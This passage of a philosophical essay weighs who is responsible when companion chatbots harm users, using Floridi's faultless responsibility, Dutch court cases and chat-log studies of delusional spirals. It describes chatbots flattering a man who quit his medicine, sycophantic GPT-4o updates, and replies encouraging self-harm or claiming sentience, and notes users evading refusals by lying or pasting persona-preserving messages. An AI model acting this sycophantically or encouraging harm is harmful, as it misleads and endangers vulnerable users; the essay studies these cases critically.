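The man's aims may have changed as well. Perhaps he began by wanting to be free of the medicine and ended up wanting not to disappoint the chatbot. If so, his original choice explains less of what he did in the third week than it seems to. The theory only suggests this possibility, and someone would have to check the messages and, if he was willing, ask him.

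The theory cannot settle how much the man's lie should count against D's failure to test for such lies, or whether his illness excuses him. It also does not distinguish well between good and bad motives at P. Suppose P told the chatbot always to be encouraging, either to comfort lonely people or to keep them paying after its own staff had warned that the instruction was dangerous. The instruction and its effect on the man could be the same in both cases, but P would deserve far more blame in the second.

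Waelbers's questions would have helped P either way. Before launching the app, P's staff could have asked what a friend who always encourages people would do for someone making a dangerous mistake.

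## Distributed moral responsibility without fault

The philosopher Luciano Floridi offers a rule for dividing responsibility across a network, which Latour's theory lacks. When harmless acts by many agents combine to do harm, he would by default hold each of them fully responsible, whatever they intended. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, calls this responsibility faultless because it requires no proof that anyone meant harm or was careless. He would therefore hold many people responsible for harms where Matthias saw nobody to blame.

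### How harmless acts add up

The rule covers what Floridi calls distributed moral actions. These are good or bad results that a network of agents produces through steps that are each morally neutral or negligible. The tragedy of the commons is a familiar example. One more cow on a shared pasture makes no noticeable difference, but if every villager adds one, the animals strip it bare.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Some of the feedback came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so users may have contributed a little too, without doing anything wrong,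 by approving pleasant answers. The example fits Floridi's definition only partly, because one company made all the changes and could test them together.

Floridi thinks that moral philosophers overlook such cases because they judge people by their intentions, and intentions do not carry over from an act to everything that follows from it. He puts this in two formulas. They are given here in a shorter notation, where M(A, *a*) stands for "A means to bring about *a*" and *a* ⇒ *b* for "*a* causes *b*":

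(i) ¬ [(M(A, *a*) ∧ (*a* ⇒ *b*)) → M(A, *b*)]

(ii) ¬ [(M(A, *a*) ∧ M(B, *b*) ∧ ((*a* ∧ *b*) ⇒ *C*)) → M(A and B, *C*)]

The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that", ∧ means "and", and → means "it follows that". Formula (i) is about one person. If Alice opens a window to cool the room and the draught wakes the baby, it doesn't follow that she meant to wake the baby. Formula (ii) extends this to people whose acts combine. Suppose an engineer means to make a model helpful to pharmacists, a designer means to make a character encouraging, and the resulting chatbot congratulates a sick man on giving up his medicine. It doesn't follow that they meant that to happen. Both formulas are consistent with people sometimes intending the combined result.

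If blame requires intention, we cannot blame anyone for *C*. Floridi avoids this problem by starting from whoever is affected. He writes that ethics may focus "on the cook, on the cooking or on the cooked". We can tell that a man in hospital is worse off than he was a month ago without knowing what anyone intended.

This is true, but a flood also leaves people worse off and nobody is responsible for it. Floridi therefore needs a further reason to hold the agents responsible, and he argues that doing so should lead them to produce better outcomes. He also exaggerates how much ordinary ethics depends on intention. We often blame people for carelessness, and Voinea and colleagues' case against chatbot companies requires only that the companies could have foreseen the harm. Floridi's rule adds something only where nobody intended the harm and nobody was careless.

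### The five steps

Floridi's method goes as follows:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Make every agent in the network equally and maximally responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is satisfactory.

If four agents are responsible "equally and maximally", each bears full responsibility rather than a quarter of it. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not to be "cut up, like a pie". A person can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it, and other people's involvement does not excuse them. Floridi allows exceptions to this default. Agents who can show that they had no part in the interactions bear no responsibility, and others may bear a lower degree of it.

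The third step is inspired by back propagation, the method used to train neural networks, including the models behind chatbots. Software measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, then works backwards through the network, adjusting the strength of each connection to reduce the error. Floridi sees society as a similar network. People's interactions turn past events and present circumstances into an outcome, and if the outcome is bad, responsibility is passed back to everyone who helped to produce it. Society then uses laws, codes of conduct and incentives to change how those people interact.

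The comparison with back propagation counts against dividing responsibility equally. Back propagation calculates how much a small change in each connection would alter the error, and makes the largest changes where they would reduce it most. A society that copied this would put most of the responsibility on whoever could do most to improve the outcome.

Floridi takes from strict liability the idea that someone can be held responsible for damage without having been at fault. The law has long applied strict liability to people who keep animals and to makers of defective products, but whether it applies to chatbot companies is a separate question. Floridi says he uses it as an inspiration, not a template. He also keeps responsibility with the individual agents, whereas corporate liability shifts it to the organisation they work for.

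The third idea Floridi borrows, common knowledge, comes from logic. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge. Floridi hopes that if all the agents know that they will all be responsible, they will restrain themselves and one another, and the harm may never happen, so he does not see the rule mainly as a way of dealing with culprits.

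The method also requires somebody to decide what counts as a satisfactory outcome, and Floridi deliberately leaves that open. He regards his rule as part of a society's "infraethics", his 2013 term for moral infrastructure that is neither good nor bad in itself but makes good or bad results easier to reach. The five steps could therefore make things worse. For example, a company that judged its chatbot by the number of thumbs-up could follow them faithfully and make the chatbot more flattering each time.

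### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the rule with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they do not endanger others, but not three. As Floridi tells it, the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 1948 that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, because each could very easily have put things right. It seems natural to hold only the newcomer responsible, but any of the three only had to brake for a moment and drop back.

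Dutch law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede outside harbours. In 1931 a fourth boat tied up next to three others, and the same court held only the fourth responsible. As with the three cyclists, the row was too wide only because every boat was in it. But the fourth crew could have put things right much more easily than the other three crews.

The cases differ in how easily each party could have corrected the situation. Floridi treats them as the two ends of a scale and imagines cases in between. If one of the first three boats could easily have moved, its crew should bear some responsibility too. If a chain locks two cyclists together and a third joins them on their way to the locksmith, they should bear less responsibility than cyclists who are free to separate. Responsibility would then be proportional to each party's ability to avoid the harm.

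This is easier to apply than a rule that divides responsibility by causal contribution, because we can see that a cyclist can brake without deciding how to measure causal contribution. Kiener discusses a difficulty with measuring it that the philosopher Sara Bernstein noticed. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one case either bullet would have killed, and in another it took both. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, each assassin contributes more in the first case. If it means making a difference, each contributes more in the second, because either could have saved the victim by not firing.

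Ability to prevent harm can also be defined too strictly. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a 2025 paper on group decisions, counts people as responsible only if they had an action that guaranteed prevention whatever anyone else did. It gives the example of a man who braked at a yellow light with a heavy lorry close behind him. The lorry driver could not have avoided the collision even by braking, so he was not responsible for it in this sense. Under this test, a chatbot precaution that only made harm less likely would not count, and most safeguards are of that kind. The test would also treat closing an app the same as rewriting one line of its instructions, since either might guarantee that the harm did not occur. Floridi's question about how easily a party could have acted avoids both problems.

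Sometimes no party can prevent the harm alone. A developer may know that its model treats false stories as true, and a platform may know that many of its users are ill, but neither would see the danger without the other's information. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first work out how much blame a group deserves for an outcome its members could have avoided together, then divide that blame among them. Under such an approach, two firms that could have prevented the harm by sharing what they knew could not escape responsibility by pointing out that each was helpless alone.

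### The medicine case with equal shares

To apply the five steps to the man who said he was a pharmacist, we first name the outcome. A fair description is that a sick man stopped taking a prescribed medicine with a chatbot's help and encouragement, and ended up in hospital. The network certainly includes developer D, platform P and the man. (Floridi thinks that some artificial agents can belong to such networks. We consider later whether the model could be one of them.) It may also include the raters who preferred friendly replies during training and the earlier users whose clicks rewarded warm ones, since the method sets no obvious limit on who belongs to the network.

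The third step makes all of them fully responsible. D would have to reconsider how its model treats unverified claims, P would have to reconsider its character's constant encouragement, and the man would have to ask a doctor next time. They would then watch for similar cases and repeat the steps if the changes did not work.

The advantage of this is that neither D nor P can send the man to the other, because each is fully responsible whatever the other did.

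The drawback is that the verdict is the same whether D tested its model for false claims or never thought to, and whether P's staff missed the conversation or saw a warning and did nothing. It also holds a rater who once preferred a friendly answer, and a man who may have been too ill to judge the danger, as responsible as the company that sold him a companion chatbot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to placing the full regulatory burden on any one party, since that party would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Placing the full burden on every party makes the same mistake with each of them.

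### The medicine case with weighted shares

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests starting with a map of everyone involved, then asking whether to assign more responsibility to a few key actors who had more control. Under Floridi's proportional rule, the third step means asking what each party could have done and how hard it would have been.

| | To prevent the schedule | To prevent three weeks of praise |
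|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Train the model to distrust a claim that follows a refusal. Feasible, but some honest pharmacists would lose useful answers | Train the model not to cheer people on when they stop treatment. Feasible, with little loss to anyone |
| Platform P | Block personal medicine schedules in a companion app. Easy | Change the character's instructions, or have software look for signs of danger in the messages. Easy |
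| The man | Tell the truth, or ask a doctor. Easy if he was well, hard if illness clouded his judgement | Stop, or tell someone else. Probably harder each week |

P now has the largest share, above all for the praise. D's share is substantial but smaller for the schedule, because the precaution would have disadvantaged other people. The man's share depends on his state of mind. The raters and earlier users have almost no share, since none of them could have done anything about this conversation.

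Several sources support dividing responsibility unequally. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) divide responsibility for a chatbot's output among developers, institutions, users and society, and argue that each party's share should match the kind of influence it has. They insist that sharing responsibility neither dilutes it nor makes it equal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave developers of general-purpose models median ratings from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. They rated users and other affected people as moderately responsible at most. However, the experts were judging who should deal with broad risks, and they might assign more responsibility to a user who lies to get round a refusal.

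The weighted version is hard to distinguish from ordinary blame. A company that could easily have prevented a harm and did nothing was usually careless. One that had already taken every easy precaution has a small share under the weighted rule, and would also have a good defence against a charge of negligence. The two approaches give different answers mainly when a party could easily have prevented the harm but had no reason to know about it. If P's character had a dangerous habit that no sensible test would have found, P would not be to blame, even though changing one line of the character's instructions would have stopped the praise. Most people would hesitate to condemn P for that, but would be much more willing to say that P must make the change now.

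### Is it fair to those who could do nothing?

Floridi accepts that his rule may seem unfair, and gives two replies. The first is that some responsibility is tragic. People can be responsible for a harm they could not have prevented, as Tony Honoré argued in his work on what he called outcome responsibility. Honoré thought we become responsible for results simply by intervening in the world, even if we have bad luck.

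How convincing Floridi's reply is depends on what we mean by "responsible". We may well expect the blameless lorry driver in Kiener's example to speak to the child's parents, but not to accept blame. Floridi is inconsistent about whether responsibility includes blame. He describes the agents in the network as "blameable/praisable", but later writes that the aim is to prevent harm and not to blame or punish anyone. His reply works only for responsibility that does not include blame.

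Floridi also replies that people will know the rule in advance. Dutch cyclists can avoid trouble because they know that all three will pay if a third one joins. D and P might be able to do the same, since they have lawyers and can plan for the rule before they release anything, but a lonely man who installs an app cannot. Even among people who know the rule, some may find it much harder to act on than others. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive risks less by opposing a boss's immoral plan than a young employee does.

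Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, raise a related objection about time. They imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best safeguards available. Somebody then replaces the underlying model with a more capable one that can get past them. If nobody could have anticipated this, blaming the toolmaker means judging its earlier decisions by knowledge that did not exist when it made them. They accept that the toolmaker still helped to cause the harm and may have duties that come with the role. The same problem arises with companion apps, because a filter that P tested carefully could stop working when D updates its model. P would then have a duty to repair the filter, but would not be at fault for the first failure unless it had neglected to test the update.

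### Too much caution, or too little action

Floridi worries that people who are fully responsible for whatever a network does may decide to leave it. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and a careless third cyclist could make a careful one stop riding with others just by joining them. Similarly, reckless drivers stay safe on a motorway because everyone else is careful. Floridi would still blame individuals for their own recklessness, and he suggests incentives and something like insurance to encourage reasonable risks.

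A little more caution would not harm companion apps. The greater danger is that careful developers would leave the market. If D is fully responsible for every app that uses its model, however well it tests, it may stop renting the model to companion apps, and P may turn to a less careful developer. Weighted shares reduce this danger because, unlike under equal shares, each precaution D takes lowers its share.

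The opposite worry is that nobody will act on a responsibility that everyone shares. Floridi acknowledges this, complaining that "too often 'distributed' turns into 'diffused'". He replies that making each agent fully responsible gives more people a reason to call for caution. He adds that we already blame leaders for their subordinates' mistakes even when the leaders knew nothing about them, and that his rule is only a more precise version of this practice.

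But blaming a leader makes one identifiable person responsible for acting, an advantage that the more precise version may lose. The fourth of Floridi's steps, correcting the outcome, is not assigned to anyone. In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 29.5% of participants thought that managing the risks of generative AI should be a joint effort. That view is reasonable, but each party could agree with it and wait for the others to act. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o sycophantic, the company began correcting the problem quickly because it controlled the model and did not need to wait for users to change their behavior. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company rolled back the update and then began changing its training methods and system prompts.

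Weighting by ability also helps here because it shows who should act first. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on two philosophers who develop this idea further. Iris Marion Young, writing about sweatshops, held that everyone connected to an unjust system shares a duty to change it, including the workers it exploits, but each person's part depends on their position and power to act. Karl-Otto Apel thought that people who share responsibility must also make sure that somebody takes on each task. In the medicine case, this would mean that the man could help by describing what happened to him, while D and P would have to agree on who will fix what and by when. Young's workers share the duty to change the system without being to blame for it, and the same distinction applies to a user whom a chatbot has harmed.

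### Deliberate misuse is not a neutral act

Floridi's rule is for morally neutral acts that together cause harm, so it does not straightforwardly cover people who set out to do wrong, such as the 4chan organisers who urged others to flood Tay with slurs or the Grok users who asked for sexual images of strangers. Holding the user, the company and an uninvolved engineer equally responsible in such cases would understate the user's responsibility.

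Floridi can answer that distributed responsibility does not remove individual responsibility, as he says of reckless drivers. We should therefore first assign ordinary blame to anyone who meant harm or was careless, and apply his rule only to what remains. Germani and Spitale show how this might work when a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment is effective and then presents the answer as an objective summary. The user is responsible for framing the request deceptively and for not checking the result. The developer is responsible if the model goes along with the request or invents references, and an institution is responsible if it lets such summaries into important decisions without verifying them.

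The man's lie about being a pharmacist falls somewhere between these cases. It was deliberate, so it is not neutral, but he did not mean to hurt anyone. He deserves whatever mild blame his state of mind justifies, and faultless responsibility should not add to it. The praise fits Floridi's rule better, at least if D and P were both careful, because then nobody did anything wrong in making the chatbot warm.

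The rule fits best when a user steers a chatbot without realising it, as in a long conversation that gradually turns gloomy. No single message is wrong, and perhaps no design decision is either. Floridi's method would at least stop the companies from treating the result as nobody's concern. But the user cannot see how the model works or compare this conversation with thousands of others, so the duty to correct the pattern should fall mostly on the companies that can.

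## Whether the model itself can be to blame

Floridi's method assigns responsibility to every agent in a network, and he thinks that some artificial agents can belong to such networks. In the medicine case, the model could therefore share responsibility with D, P and the man. The obvious reason to include it is that it generated three weeks of praise, and nobody at either company wrote any of it. If one of P's employees had sent those messages, we would blame the employee first.

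### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can do good or evil without having free will or mental states. They call this "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

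Whether a chatbot has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of details that an observer chooses to consider. The man in the medicine case sees only messages, so the chatbot seems to him to adapt when it treats him differently after he says he is a pharmacist. D's engineers know that the parameters stayed the same and that his claim became part of the input. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Current chatbots are far from being such agents.

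Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect a moral threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. This is a reasonable way to set a safety test but a strange way to judge character. If the threshold for a chatbot were never to give anyone a personal schedule for stopping a prescribed medicine, one such reply among millions of sound answers would make the chatbot evil.

They also separate morality from responsibility. They think an animal can be a source of evil without being responsible for it, and the model in the medicine case could be too. We can then call the model's conduct bad, but someone else still has to answer for it.

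### A duty for the model

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, goes further in *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (*Topoi*, 2025). In the abstract posted on PhilPeople, Noh attributes the responsibility gap to "human-centered requirements" such as intention and control, which neither the people involved nor the AI system can meet. Noh accepts that AI lacks the consciousness and intention that blame requires, but argues that an AI system that is autonomous enough can share with people a duty to prevent harm. This responsibility is forward-looking, so Noh is not proposing that we blame chatbots.

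It is hard to say how much autonomy is enough. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, and reject the search for a single threshold. A chatbot may strongly influence someone's relationships but have very little of an adult's ability to run a life. One of their examples is CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" modelled on a Snapchat influencer, which had about 1,000 customers paying a dollar a minute in May 2023. They warn that common sense is a poor guide to agency, because companies have commercial reasons to make products that fool us. If we judged autonomy by how lifelike a chatbot seems, a company could give its chatbot a share of the duty by making it seem more lifelike.

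A duty also normally guides whoever has it. A nurse who learns that she must check a patient's identity can decide to do so, but a model will question a suspicious claim only if its training or instructions make that likely. So in practice, "the model has a duty to question the man's story" means that D should train it to do so and P should not instruct it otherwise. Noh's idea is still useful as a standard for how a model should behave, since nobody else may be present when a user writes something alarming, but people have to make the model meet that standard.

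### Why a model does not deserve blame

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a five-step argument against blaming language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Having these abilities is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
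4. Language models lack both abilities.
5. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet compares a model's text to the reading on a thermometer. "22°C" means something only to the people who read it, and the thermometer can be faulty but not mistaken. He also denies that the randomness in a model's replies amounts to choice. The same message may get a different reply the second time, just as a die may land differently on a second roll without choosing to.

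The claim that a model's words mean nothing to it is the weaker part of the argument. Keshet points out that models learn to predict text, and writes that they do not generate their own text during training. This overlooks the second round of training, which uses replies the model has generated. That round doesn't show that models understand anything, but an argument about what training leaves out should account for it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), other philosophers hold that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough.

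In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares corporations with AI systems. Both are non-human, pursue goals and make a difference to society, and he asks whether both could bear responsibility. A company has no consciousness of its own, but it contains people who can understand a criticism, change a policy and pay compensation. When someone criticises a model, the developer's staff have to do these things, so a person who blames companies may not have to blame models too.

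The parallel would be closer for an AI system that no company controlled. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that people trust to settle disputes and that outlasts its owner. It recommends finding ways to hold such a system, or some entity associated with it, accountable. That may be sensible when no owner can be found, but D and P are easy to find.

### What a chatbot's apology lacks

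Chatbots often seem to accept responsibility because they apologise readily. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to "help make things right" before it had found out what the answer was about.

Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's description of the most serious kind of apology. Such an apology has twelve features, including accepting blame, identifying the moral principle at stake, feeling sorrow and committing not to repeat the wrong. By this standard, Copilot's apology is little better than a bank's recorded message to callers on hold. But Smith's list describes an ideal, and a person's apology can be real without meeting it.

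Their main argument rests on the purpose of an apology, which is to repair a relationship. The offender renounces the wrong, and the victim, by accepting the apology, treats the offender as accountable and able to keep a commitment. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, so there is no change of heart for the victim to accept, and better behaviour later would not prove otherwise. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unjustified. This supports Keshet's claim that models do not treat their actions as their own, since a chatbot that retracts right answers as readily as wrong ones is not committed to either.

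Treating the apology as make-believe doesn't help much. When users pretend that a chatbot is stating a fact, as in Mallory's account, they can learn something true about the world, but when they pretend that it is sorry, they usually learn nothing beyond the pretence. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more for graver errors and refused to apologise when they had made none.

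Part of their case, that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, is weaker now that many platforms store notes about users. But memory does not provide the missing commitment, because a chatbot cannot retrain itself. A note may stop it from repeating a mistake with one user, but only the developer can promise that the model will stop making that mistake with everyone.

A chatbot that cannot apologise could still be accountable, just as a fraudster incapable of a sincere apology is still accountable for the fraud. But the reasons Magnus and colleagues give for thinking chatbots cannot apologise would also rule out accountability, at least in the sense of answering for what one has done. Something without beliefs, intentions or commitments cannot explain why it thought an action was justified. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argues that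 a machine asked why it did something could at best describe what caused it.

Chatbots often cannot do even that reliably. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a DuckDuckGo chatbot, running on the Llama model, why it would not provide links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sources. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons and said it had no insight into the policy. Anyone who wanted the real reason would have had to ask the companies. The same is true of the gap Löhr describes, where a chatbot makes a promise and nobody seems bound by it.

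People can still judge a chatbot's replies. *Asymmetric Communication* describes the replies as "objects of assessment" for people, although the model commits itself to nothing. Noh's duty still applies too, if we understand it as a standard for the model's behaviour.

### Retraining, restriction and withdrawal

Sanctions on a model could resemble re-education, probation or execution. The developer could retrain it to generate the harmful kind of reply less often. The developer or the platform could also restrict it, for example by blocking certain subjects or cutting off its access to stored notes, or withdraw it altogether, as Microsoft did with Tay.

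One way to tell blame from repair is to ask whether the measure depends on a past wrong. Suppose D had discovered before release that its model treated anyone who claimed to be a pharmacist as one. Nobody would have been harmed yet, but D should have retrained the model in the same way. D should also retrain a model that gave correct medical advice if doctors later found that advice dangerous. The risk justifies the repair, and the man's injury is evidence of that risk and makes the repair more urgent. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about aggressive dogs, which people put down for the same reason they scrap an unsafe car.

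Retraining comes closest to punishing a model because, like a fine, it makes the behaviour less likely. But a fine gives a person a reason to change, which they can accept, resent or ignore, whereas retraining adjusts the model's parameters directly and does not require the model to understand what it did.

People may still want to see a model punished. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma* retells an ancient story from the Greek island of Thasos about a statue of Theagenes. One of his enemies flogged the statue every night until it fell and killed him. The dead man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea. The verdict was absurd, but it removed a dangerous object and may have comforted the sons. Withdrawing a chatbot might comfort a bereaved family in the same way, and that would be a good reason to do it openly. But other people, such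 as hospital pharmacists, would lose a model they use for their work, while the model itself would lose nothing if it has no experiences.

### Whether blaming the model protects the company

The practical objection to blaming models is that companies could use them as scapegoats. An article on AIhub warns that attributing a failure to a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and released it. Goethe-Institut's *The AI Decision-making Dilemma* predicts that "The AI said so" will become an increasingly easy excuse. Microsoft came close to this excuse in its first statement about Tay, which put the bot's offensive replies down to learning. California has barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

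Noh and Kiener can reply that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out, so blaming the model need not reduce the company's blame. Most people seem to think of responsibility this way. In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, Noh finds that people who hold an AI system responsible also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. But that finding alone does not show that manufacturers get as much blame as they would if nobody blamed the AI.

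The reply works for moral responsibility but not for compensation. If a court set the man's damages at $100,000 and assigned 30% of the fault to the model, either the companies would pay the model's $30,000, which would make its share theirs in practice, or the man would not receive that money. Public attention is also limited, so debating whether a chatbot is evil leaves less time to ask who approved its release.

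It is therefore safer to criticise the model's behaviour but blame only people and companies. Investigators can say that the model was too credulous and too flattering without excusing anyone. If a company describes its own product as credulous, it is describing a fault that it should fix.

### The model's part in the medicine case

The model is not to blame for what happened to the man who said he was a pharmacist. It generated the schedule and the praise, and both were bad replies. But it did not decide to deceive or neglect him, and anything D or P did to it would only be repair.

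The chatbot's autonomy still matters when judging the companies. Suppose it sent some of the praise without waiting for a message from the man. This would make it more autonomous by Floridi and Sanders's definition, and closer to having the duty that Noh describes. But it could do this only if P set up the app to allow it. The more freedom P gave the chatbot to approach a man who might be ill, the more carefully P should have checked what it was telling him.

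D and P should repair the model and the character's instructions, and P should withdraw the character if it keeps praising people for stopping treatment. If the man complains to the chatbot, it will probably apologise at once, and he may start to trust it again. He needs the apology and the explanation to come from D and P, who can find out what went wrong and fix it.

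## Evidence on whether users steer chatbots or chatbots steer users

If only people and companies can be to blame, a verdict on the man, D and P depends heavily on who steered the conversation. A company's lawyers will argue that the user steered the chatbot, and a family's lawyers will argue the opposite. Researchers have recently begun to measure this, and their results suggest that users and chatbots influence each other, and that the developer's choices strongly affect how far a chatbot will go along with a user toward harm.

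### What users ask for on Character.AI

Some users steer chatbots, because they come for a story and specify which one they want. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected more than 5.7 million character descriptions that users had written for Character.AI, and analysed 2,468 of them closely. Of the 1,468 most popular characters in that sample, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% had an imbalance of power, often with the character in charge, and 22% involved violence or abuse. When such a character bullies the user, the reply may be what its creator intended.

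The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities for the site's users. Some users complained that characters turned sexual unprompted, and one described a character that proposed marriage after a single compliment. Many more complained that the site's filters were too strict, and some traded tips for getting round them. So either a user's persistence or the chatbot's own tendencies can lead to the same kind of reply.

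Users disagreed about who was responsible for unwanted replies. Some blamed the character's creator, and some creators accepted the blame and took their characters offline to rework them. Other creators put disclaimers in the character's greeting because they did not fully control what the character would write. Some people blamed the company, while others asked the complaining user what they had done to make the character behave like that. These posts are opinions, so they don't establish who was right. The researchers saw no actual conversations, and a character's description shows only what its creator wanted.

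### Logs from people who became delusional

Chat logs show both sides of the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers obtained many of the logs through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 labels, including one for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

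The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21% they implied that they themselves had feelings or consciousness. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as others. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become romantic.

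The users also steered the chatbots. One had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Both people were losing touch with reality, though a lawyer could describe the first as deliberately getting round a safeguard and the second as engaging in ordinary role-play. So how hard a user worked to steer a chatbot is a poor guide to how clearly they were thinking.

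Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. A company could hardly blame the worst of these replies on users deceiving the chatbot, since the users had just written openly about what they were thinking.

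### Who influenced whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same collection of messages to estimate how strongly each side influenced the other. They first labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' did.

In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with time. For the chatbot's next message, the model can be written as

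log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The chatbot's baseline tendency is *α*. The user's earlier delusional messages add up to *z*₁ and the chatbot's own earlier ones to *z*₂, while *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how strongly each total counts. Each message's contribution to a total decays exponentially at a rate *λ*, so it halves every (ln 2)/*λ* turns. A second equation of the same form covers the user's next message. Together they give four lines of influence:

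| Influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Turns until it halves | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect fades quickly. After about two turns, the chatbot has more influence on the user than the user has on it. The largest average effect is the chatbot's influence on itself, which roughly triples the odds that its next message will be delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning once set in motion.

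This makes sense because the model's input includes its own earlier replies, and the model tends to stay consistent with them. The developer can change that tendency through training. A user can start a new conversation, but somebody deep in a delusion may see no reason to. If the estimates are right, a user who introduces a delusional idea is not solely responsible for it persisting over hundreds of messages.

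Mehta and colleagues also tested the opposite view, that chatbots merely echo their users. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the data significantly worse (likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, three degrees of freedom). With so many messages, though, even a weak relationship would produce a significant result. The test is better evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's messages than that they change the user's mind.

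### Why logs do not prove that a reply caused an injury

To show that a reply injured someone, we would have to know what would have happened without it, but a log records only what did happen. Mehta and colleagues rely on Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if knowing the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Causes normally pass this test, but a series can also pass it without being a cause.

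Suppose a man's illness is getting worse for reasons unrelated to his chatbot, and the chatbot mirrors his increasingly delusional messages. If the labelling software misses some signs of delusion in his messages but detects them in the chatbot's replies, the replies will help to predict his next message even if they don't affect him. This is a realistic worry, because human raters agreed with only about two-thirds of the software's "delusional" labels on users' messages. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

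People have long built new technology into their delusions. Television and radio have shaped the content of some delusions without necessarily causing them, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular "AI psychosis". (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions or hallucinations.) A chat log also omits most of a person's life, including lost sleep, drugs, bereavement and what friends said. Courts must still decide what caused a particular injury, and they can hear evidence about those things.

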